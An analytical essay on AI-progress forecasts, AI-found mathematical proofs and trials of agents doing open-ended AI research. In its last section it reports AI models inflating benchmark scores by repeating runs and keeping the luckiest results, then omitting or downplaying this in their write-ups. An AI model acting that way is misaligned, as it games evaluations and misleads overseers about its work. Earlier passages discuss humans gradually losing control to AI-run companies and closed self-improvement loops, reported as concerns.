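Research at a constant twice the normal speed would deliver two years' progress every year, but an explosion requires the speed itself to keep rising. If progress starts at twice the normal rate and the rate doubles every six months, the first year brings about 4.3 years' progress and the second about 17. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

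The futurist Ramez Naam had reached the opposite conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that steady progress has required exponentially more resources, so some of AI's help may only keep progress from slowing.

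Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement k times as large. An initial improvement of size 1 then produces a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. If the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for unlimited growth, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11 to 25% to the progress that people and hardware would make anyway.

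METR's estimate, published six weeks later, suggests a stronger loop. In the same simple version, a 1.7-fold acceleration corresponds to a k of about 0.4, and a 1.3-fold one to about 0.2. Both values are too low for an explosion, but they describe only a single moment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, while Naam expects progress to get harder. One company's figures over a few months are too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

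Erdil still thought an explosion unlikely after METR published its assessment. His discussion with Kokotajlo focused on a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves enormously by using a fixed supply of computing power and data more efficiently. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on, including the need for a serious plan even at the lower probability.

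### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who expected fast progress have predicted AI capabilities more accurately. Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and treating their six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

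| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
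| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Forecasters in the table were far too low on benchmarks, somewhat too low on use and revenue, and about right on the wider economy. Narayanan's framework predicts this pattern, since it places the slow steps after the model. However, someone who expects an explosion in 2027 would also expect small effects on GDP in 2026. Todd, who thought in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The economic figures so far are therefore consistent with both views.

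The AI Futures Project also has a mixed record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Todd considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts available.

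The group's dates have moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which had a chance of less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

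A model that was this far off by November could also be wrong about 2027, in either direction. The forecasters publish dates and grade them, which is a strength that Narayanan's forecast lacks. His "over decades" is so broad that nobody could prove it wrong for many years.

### Disagreements about capability and about diffusion

Even if AI that can automate all white-collar work exists by the end of 2027, companies will still have to put it to use. A forecast of what AI can do becomes a forecast about jobs only with an estimate of how quickly the obstacles outside the laboratory would fall. The table multiplies the two. It takes 15% as the middle of Erdil's range for an explosion and 60% as an example of Kokotajlo's "over 50%", and uses two invented figures for the chance that such AI would clear the obstacles within a few years:

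| | Obstacles fall quickly: 10% | Obstacles fall quickly: 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion: 15% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Explosion: 60% | 6% | 30% |

Narayanan could accept Kokotajlo's view of capability and still think it unlikely that most jobs will disappear suddenly. But his statement that there is "no world" in which a laboratory's decision puts everyone out of work is true only if one of the two probabilities is zero, and his evidence supports only a low probability. The history of slow adoption is also a less reliable guide if AI can do the reorganising itself.

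Clark's lecture was mostly about AI's capabilities and the speed of science. He said that "the singularity is here", using the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. He cited AI's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses designed from scratch and largely AI-designed drugs in trials. He also said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

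The code figure has the same weakness Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where a huge increase in code led to a modest increase in releases. The drugs still have to get through trials. Clark's most relevant example is robotics. He said AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself, which would speed up physical experiments in biology and materials science. If this progress on a bottleneck outside the computer continues, the distinction between what a company can solve in the laboratory and what it can't will become less clear.

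Narayanan's side clarified its position with the launch of STABL, the research organisation he co-founded in November. Kapoor and colleagues charted responses to AI by whether people take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They use the term "technological determinism" for the view that accepts the potential but neglects the bottlenecks, on the assumption that superintelligence will overcome all obstacles. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics.

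They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. STABL addresses both axes. It forecasts that capabilities will keep improving quickly and calls for reforming institutions so that society can benefit, rather than using them mainly to slow the technology down.

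This narrows the dispute about capability, but STABL's founders and the AI Futures Project still disagree over whether success on verifiable tasks will carry over to open-ended research. Several experiments have tested this question directly. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they found it hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Erdil's position is close to one, since he thinks full automation is probably about 14 years away but sees a real chance that it will come much sooner.

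### Companies run by AI

Narayanan's case for slow change is partly about what people should allow. He called a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. Pessimists often imagine such a world and worry that the AI may be misaligned, but he considers the damage to human dignity and democratic government catastrophic in itself. He told the audience that anyone who treats this future as inevitable and relies on alignment seemed to him to be against safety, and that preventing this future will take policy and politics.

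His argument identifies a harm that alignment research can overlook. An AI employer could follow its instructions perfectly and still leave workers with nobody to argue with and voters with nobody to hold responsible. The harm is a matter of degree, though. Many employees already have little influence over distant owners, and some might prefer a fair automated manager to a bad human one. The argument is strongest when an AI has ownership or final authority, and weaker when it only schedules shifts.

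Competition is the main obstacle to banning AI from acting without human approval. Suppose two companies use the same AI. One requires a manager to approve each important decision, which takes a day, while the other lets the AI act within minutes. If the AI is usually right, the second company can change prices and respond to customers sooner, and the first will be under pressure to approve more decisions with less thought. A country with a ban may also worry about losing business to one without it. Narayanan acknowledged that prevention will be hard, but he did not explain in the talk how countries could maintain a ban under this pressure.

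Such a ban would also be easier to write for ownership than for management, because a legislature can bar an AI system from owning shares but can't easily tell whether a human director is making decisions or signing whatever the AI recommends. Pariser described a conference panel that began with a scenario for 2027 in which agents first write most of the code, then run most of the experiments and finally set the research agenda. In the scenario, human reviewers stop saying no, and nobody ever decides to hand over control. The new worries at the conference also included "autonomous rogue corporations".

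If prevention might fail, alignment matters as a second defence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that companies hand control to AI despite the rules, and an independent 50% chance that the AI is misaligned. The chance of both is 20%. Halving either risk reduces this to 10%, and halving both reduces it to 5%. Alignment is also useful when prevention works, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps between human approvals can do harm at any step. STABL's launch statement is closer to this view than the keynote was. It describes alignment as one of a broad set of defences and calls resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

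Narayanan had also become more specific about what to prevent. In July he said he was not particularly worried about RSI. In his September note he wrote that people need not approve every task, as long as they can oversee the overall process at enough points. He warned that human control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop without such points. He considers regulating full RSI more important and more practical than limiting computing power, and welcomed a statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely.

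Narayanan is close on this point to the forecasters he disagrees with. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. More than 1,300 employees and leaders at the top laboratories have signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The urgency depends on the forecast. If the self-improvement loop could close in 2027, governments have months to define and enforce a limit, whereas Narayanan's timetable for the economy would give them decades to adapt to the consequences.

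## Machine creativity and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Narayanan discussed creativity in more detail than any other barrier to humanlike AI. He had in mind famous "Eureka moments", when someone finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated fields or problems. Language models "seem to be nowhere close to that", he said, according to the transcript in AI as Normal Technology. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains, such as the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He also called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", since nobody understands human creativity well enough to write a clear test for it.

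### Why people might be more creative

Narayanan had spent a good deal of time reading cognitive science and came away with several hypotheses, all about representations, the form in which a mind or a model holds an idea. A chess master who sees "a pinned knight" has a more useful representation of the board than a beginner who sees the positions of 32 pieces. Narayanan thinks AI has more or less caught up with people in the representations behind perception, but not in those behind reasoning and creativity.

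He credited the AI researcher François Chollet with the idea that people build their concepts from a few reusable "atoms of meaning". Someone who understands how a bathtub fills and drains can use the same idea to think about a bank account or a country's population. If human concepts share parts, people should make connections between distant fields fairly naturally.

Narayanan also suggested that a poor memory helps. People can keep only a few things in mind, so they have to find compact ways of describing a problem. A model that can store vast numbers of patterns is under less pressure to do so. People also improve their representations while they work, which is why someone can sleep on a problem and find it easier the next day. Narayanan said today's AI can't do this. Research on continual learning, which is meant to let models keep learning after training, focuses mostly on preventing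 them from forgetting what they have already learned.

He called these "just hypotheses" that need empirical tests. He also distrusted the existing studies comparing human and AI creativity, because a model's superior memory can hide its weaknesses. For example, psychologists often test creativity by asking people to list unusual uses for a brick. A person has to invent some of the answers, but a model may have read thousands of them, so its high score could reflect memory.

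The objection is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. If low scores are taken as evidence that AI lacks creativity and high scores are attributed to memory, no score can count in AI's favour. Famous unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no published answer to remember.

### The unit distance problem

One such result came seven weeks before the talk. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. With larger grids, suitably rescaled, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that it could never grow much faster than n, or more exactly, that it was at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

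On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reported that the proof used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to the standard of a top journal.

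This was an Erdős problem, so it technically falls under Narayanan's exception. But the question was narrow and the solution came from outside its field, which is the kind of connection he said models were nowhere close to making. A model's memory may be an advantage, because few specialists in geometry know several distant branches of mathematics well, while a language model has been trained on text about all of them.

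### The Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, as a doctoral student. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. Khot conjectured that if the best solution breaks even 1% of the rules, finding one that obeys just 1% of them can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. The conjecture would imply that the standard approximation method for many optimisation problems is the best that any fast algorithm can achieve, unless P = NP.

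OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, together with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counted it among 372 results that OpenAI published that day. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code in this sense spreads information over many symbols so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few. Moshkovitz called it "some alien craziness" rather than either of the codes researchers would have expected.

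Her reaction is good evidence that the construction was original, since few people knew the earlier attempts as well as she did. But she was writing on the first night, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. She found the paper horribly written and still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

Human experts were working on nearly the same problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading authority on the problem, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a related but weaker statement. Minzer had spent seven years on such questions, and the students' proof also relied on a new code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

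This is about as direct a comparison of human and machine creativity as one could get outside an experiment. Minzer's team and the AI each invented a new mathematical object for a similar purpose at about the same time, and the AI proved more with its object. Both had two decades of human research on the conjecture to build on.

OpenAI's collection was less reliable as a whole. Huxiu reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day and repaired 14 more because of sign errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers, notes that some of the results without Lean versions could have problems.

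### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three of the variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

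OpenAI refuted it in late October. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work, but it shrinks very slowly. Without the constant hidden by the O, this ratio is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result is of intellectual rather than practical importance. Fortnow later wrote that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the method that practical programs use.

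Anthropic found its own refutation independently. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), cites several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which (a × b) × c can differ from a × (b × c). Octonions are unexpected in a paper about a logic problem. If the algorithm depends on them, it is a good example of a connection between seemingly unrelated fields.

The exotic ingredients may be unnecessary. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) described an even simpler one a month later. This doesn't make the discovery less creative, because people often simplify a proof once they know one exists.

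### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly the square root of that number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the important zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line.

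In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The company did not expect these techniques to prove the hypothesis, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw "no pathway" from them to a proof.

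On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary way. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to put it into prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". This fits Narayanan's hypothesis about memory quite well, because a person could never have kept such an argument in mind and would have had to find a more compact one. But the proof exists without a compact representation, which suggests that such representations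 are less necessary for great discoveries than Narayanan thought.

His hypothesis about improving representations during the work is harder to judge. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works on a problem, but an agent can write down a new definition or an intermediate result and use it from then on, which is arguably a slower version of the same process.

### How much people directed the work

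Human involvement varied a lot, and the most famous result had the most:

| Problem | Open since | AI system | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | Internal OpenAI model | Experts described the result as autonomous |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Claude Fable 5 | A mathematician suggested the problem, and Alpöge used Claude to attack it |
| Cycle double cover | 1970s | GPT-5.6 Sol | Encouragement not to give up |
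| Unique Games | 2002 | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Internal Claude model, and an OpenAI model separately | For Claude's core algorithm, no input; staff helped to present it |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Claude | Alpöge guided the search |

The Jacobian conjecture was that if a certain kind of formula built from polynomials can be undone near every point, another such formula can undo it everywhere. Alpöge announced a counterexample on 19 July, ten days after the keynote, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The cycle double cover conjecture is that in any network that stays connected after losing any one link, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the encouragement in OpenAI's prompt.

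Alpöge himself steered the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He began in a simpler setting, then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains. A mathematician working with AI produced a proof that nobody had managed without it, which is very close to what Narayanan means by co-superintelligence. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can create alone than its fame suggests.

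The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much better evidence. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and "no human input", though someone presumably chose the problem. Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis independently, which also makes a lucky accident less likely.

The list is still a selection of successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, but notes that they lack a "denominator", the number of problems that AI attempted. Claude's August attempt included 650 ideas that didn't work. But a few clear successes matter more than the failure rate in assessing a claim that models are nowhere close to creative discovery, just as people don't judge a mathematician's creativity by the share of ideas that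 fail.

### What is left of the claim

In mathematics, Narayanan's "nowhere close" was probably already wrong when he said it, and it has since become untenable. The exception for narrow domains no longer does much to defend the claim, because OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers a range of subjects, including sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine it would be finding proofs itself in less than five years.

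Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof, so these results are weak evidence about creativity where no such check exists. This is a serious objection. Claude could work through 650 failed ideas because it could find out that they had failed. If it had proposed 650 bad theories of history instead, and a human reviewer had wrongly approved 5% of them, the reviewer would have had to read every theory and would have accepted more than 30 bad ones along with any good one.

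But the reply greatly narrows the original claim. Narayanan spoke of great feats of scientific invention in general, and many of these produced something that others could check. He also treats creativity as a separate task that AI will struggle with because nobody can score it. In mathematics, creativity is a means to an end. Nobody has to score the originality of a new code if a computer can check the theorem it helps to prove. A company can therefore reward a model for correct proofs and get creative ideas as a by-product.

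This weakens his forecast that recursive self-improvement, run as an automated loop, would mainly improve speed and efficiency. Companies can check new training methods too, by training a model with them and measuring the result, so such a loop could reward inventive ideas as well as small adjustments. But this check is much slower and more expensive than running Lean, and a good score may not mean a better model, so progress in AI research may not be as fast as in mathematics. In trials on open-ended AI research, agents have so far often failed at creative problem solving.

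The narrower claim is that AI still lacks the creativity to do work that nobody can easily check, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. The autumn's results are consistent with this claim because people had posed every problem in the table. Khot's conjecture was a creative achievement that shaped two decades of research before anyone knew whether it was true.

More proofs would not settle this. Fortnow still believes that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. If AI solved it alone, he would be wrong, but the narrower claim would still hold because a computer could check that proof too. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) extends AI's successes beyond pure mathematics, but those problems were also well-defined questions that people had already asked.

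In a better test, AI systems and leading researchers would propose new questions or concepts in a field such as biology. The organisers would record every proposal, hide who made it, and check a few years later which ones other scientists had taken up. If the best AI proposals did as well as the best human ones, the narrower claim would be false.

A quicker version would ask a model trained only on text from before 2002 for important new questions in complexity theory. If it proposed something like the Unique Games Conjecture, that would be strong evidence of the creativity Narayanan thinks is missing. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a model trained on so little text might be weak in other ways, and it might propose a good question that nobody has yet explored.

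## Experiments on whether agents can do AI research

In the talk, Narayanan announced a project to test whether agents can do AI research that nobody can score automatically. A few weeks later, his group published the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written those papers to grade the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers the agents wrote.

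Most earlier tests of automated AI research used tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small language model train faster, and agents had already beaten human experts on some of them. Other projects sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. But conference reviewers are overstretched and inconsistent, and a developer can announce one acceptance without mentioning the papers that failed. Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions with no automatic score and graders who knew the subject thoroughly.

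### How a shadow evaluation works

They call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, investigates it without seeing the paper, and writes its own. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from its training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

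Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, another major AI conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality, or "persona", down into traits that they can measure and adjust by changing the model's parameters. That paper came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

The other question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The alarm also had to use something particular to this kind of model.

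The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, further credit for renting processors, its own virtual computer and full web access. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw and could delegate work to subagents (further copies of itself). One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The team also told the agents to consult three outside AI reviewing tools.

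The team intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were almost unreadable.

### What the agents produced

| Grade | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
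| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both graders thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". But both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They also said the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own early approaches.

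Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent made a small discovery that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Before the experiment, twelve collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance that a grader would give at least a weak accept was 30%, though one put it at 95%. Most of them correctly doubted the agents' research. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, since most expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of technical errors and none did.

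The engineering success matches the group's earlier work. The group describes shadow evaluations as a kind of open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent a long, messy real-world task and read closely what it did, usually in only a few runs. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* surveyed ten such evaluations and introduced CRUX, the group's project for running them regularly. In the first CRUX trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It published a breathing-exercise app almost by itself for about $1,000 and made only two errors, according to daily.dev, a site that summarises articles for programmers. Publishing an app takes many awkward steps, but the developer knows what they are and Apple decides whether the app is acceptable, whereas a researcher has to work out what would count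 as an answer.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

- **Judgement.** The agents didn't recognise how much evidence a good paper needs, and tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data.
- **Creative problem solving.** When a reviewer criticised an experiment, they weakened the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
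- **Backtracking.** They dropped individual ideas quickly but never restarted a project that was going badly.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

The personas agent's trouble began early. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it ended its exploration after five hours, having tried only the first method and seen some encouraging results.

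### Six days of one run

The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them on real data tables, but it had introduced the changes in those tables itself.

The team had expected this kind of haste after pilot runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. In this run the subagent twice refused to let the agent stop exploring, and exploration continued into the second day. The agent still found no fundamentally new approach and changed the goal instead. It argued from its own failed attempts that nobody could build the kind of alarm the question asked for, and it started writing a paper about this negative result 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

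The agent handled the next stretch of work competently. It traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing folder and fixed the problem. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and revised it over ten rounds, each of which ended in a "weak reject". When a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

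The agent stopped with three and a half hours left. The team granted the extra day when 63 minutes remained. The agent submitted its final version two hours before the new deadline, with another weak reject from its own reviewer and 59% of its credit unspent.

Nguyen called the central argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tested only a few signals inside the model and concluded that every possible signal would fail. The agent was right about the signals it tried, which Nguyen knew from experience don't work.

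The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, not its internals. Nguyen recognised this alarm as earlier researchers' work. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The design may have encouraged this result. The agent had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that it had failed, so a negative paper was the natural choice. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a human researcher would have abandoned the approach while there was still time to try another.

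### What the AI reviewers noticed

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both it and Africa complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked. Nguyen objected to drawing a general conclusion from a few failures, and the AI reviewer had already pointed out that six failed statistics did not establish one.

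The agents had the right criticism but failed to identify which parts mattered. The last AI review of the personas paper listed 20 weaknesses, and that of the Africa paper listed 7. A fatal flaw in the data appeared alongside minor complaints, and the agent treated them about equally. One outside tool recommended acceptance, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, a company could train a model to do better research by rewarding it whenever an AI reviewer approves of its work, just as companies now reward models for code that passes its tests. Open-ended research would then be more like a verifiable task, and the distinction between the two, on which much of Narayanan's argument depends, would matter less.

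The experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer is good enough for this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. An easy check would be to mix the two original papers with others of known quality and see whether the same reviewer could tell the good ones from the bad. Even if it could, a model trained to get the reviewer's approval might learn to exploit flaws in the reviewer's judgment.

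Human judgements are noisy too. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from experienced safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. Although it looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimates that other researchers would agree with the test's labels only 77% of the time. A model can learn from labels like these, but they are a much weaker signal than a proof checker's.

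### How much two rejected papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could answer half of such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the count because they show the same mistakes in both runs and in the pilots.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. They are also co-authors of the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, is an author of the original alarm paper. This could have lowered the grades, but probably not by enough to explain them. For example, the original personas paper had 15 figures in its main text, while the agent's had one diagram and no plots of its results.

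The trial had no human researcher working under the same six-day limit. The original authors took months and used far more processor time, so the trial compares six days of an agent's work with a much longer human effort. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the graders objected mainly to bad choices rather than to too few experiments. They also based the budgets on the original authors' estimates for a single question from each paper.

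Narayanan and Kapoor, who were on the core team, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with different views and released the reviews and much of the underlying material. They also want critics on the core team of future trials.

The collaborators disagreed about how to interpret the failures. The core team attributes them to a lack of creativity and judgement, while others attribute them to "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to an early idea and can't escape it. Lock-in might be easier to fix, for instance by regularly handing the question to a copy of the agent that knows nothing about the failed attempts. The agents could have done this with subagents, but they rarely did.

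A poor scaffold could also have caused some of the problems. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models forced 14 restarts in the alarm run, and each one erased part of the agent's working memory. The team therefore repeated that question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset with real changes in it, a clear improvement, but it also ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result.

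The tested models are now out of date, as several more capable ones have come out since. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In November Kapoor and colleagues still described the two trials as their "first results" and said they would repeat them regularly. Until they do, the best evidence on newer models comes from other groups.

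### Inventing a training method

In October, the research group Epoch AI reported a test called InnovationEval, which still required a new idea but added a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

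On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results, and their reasoning shows that they knew the effect this would have. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If luck alone typically moves a useless method's score by about one point (a standard deviation of one), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

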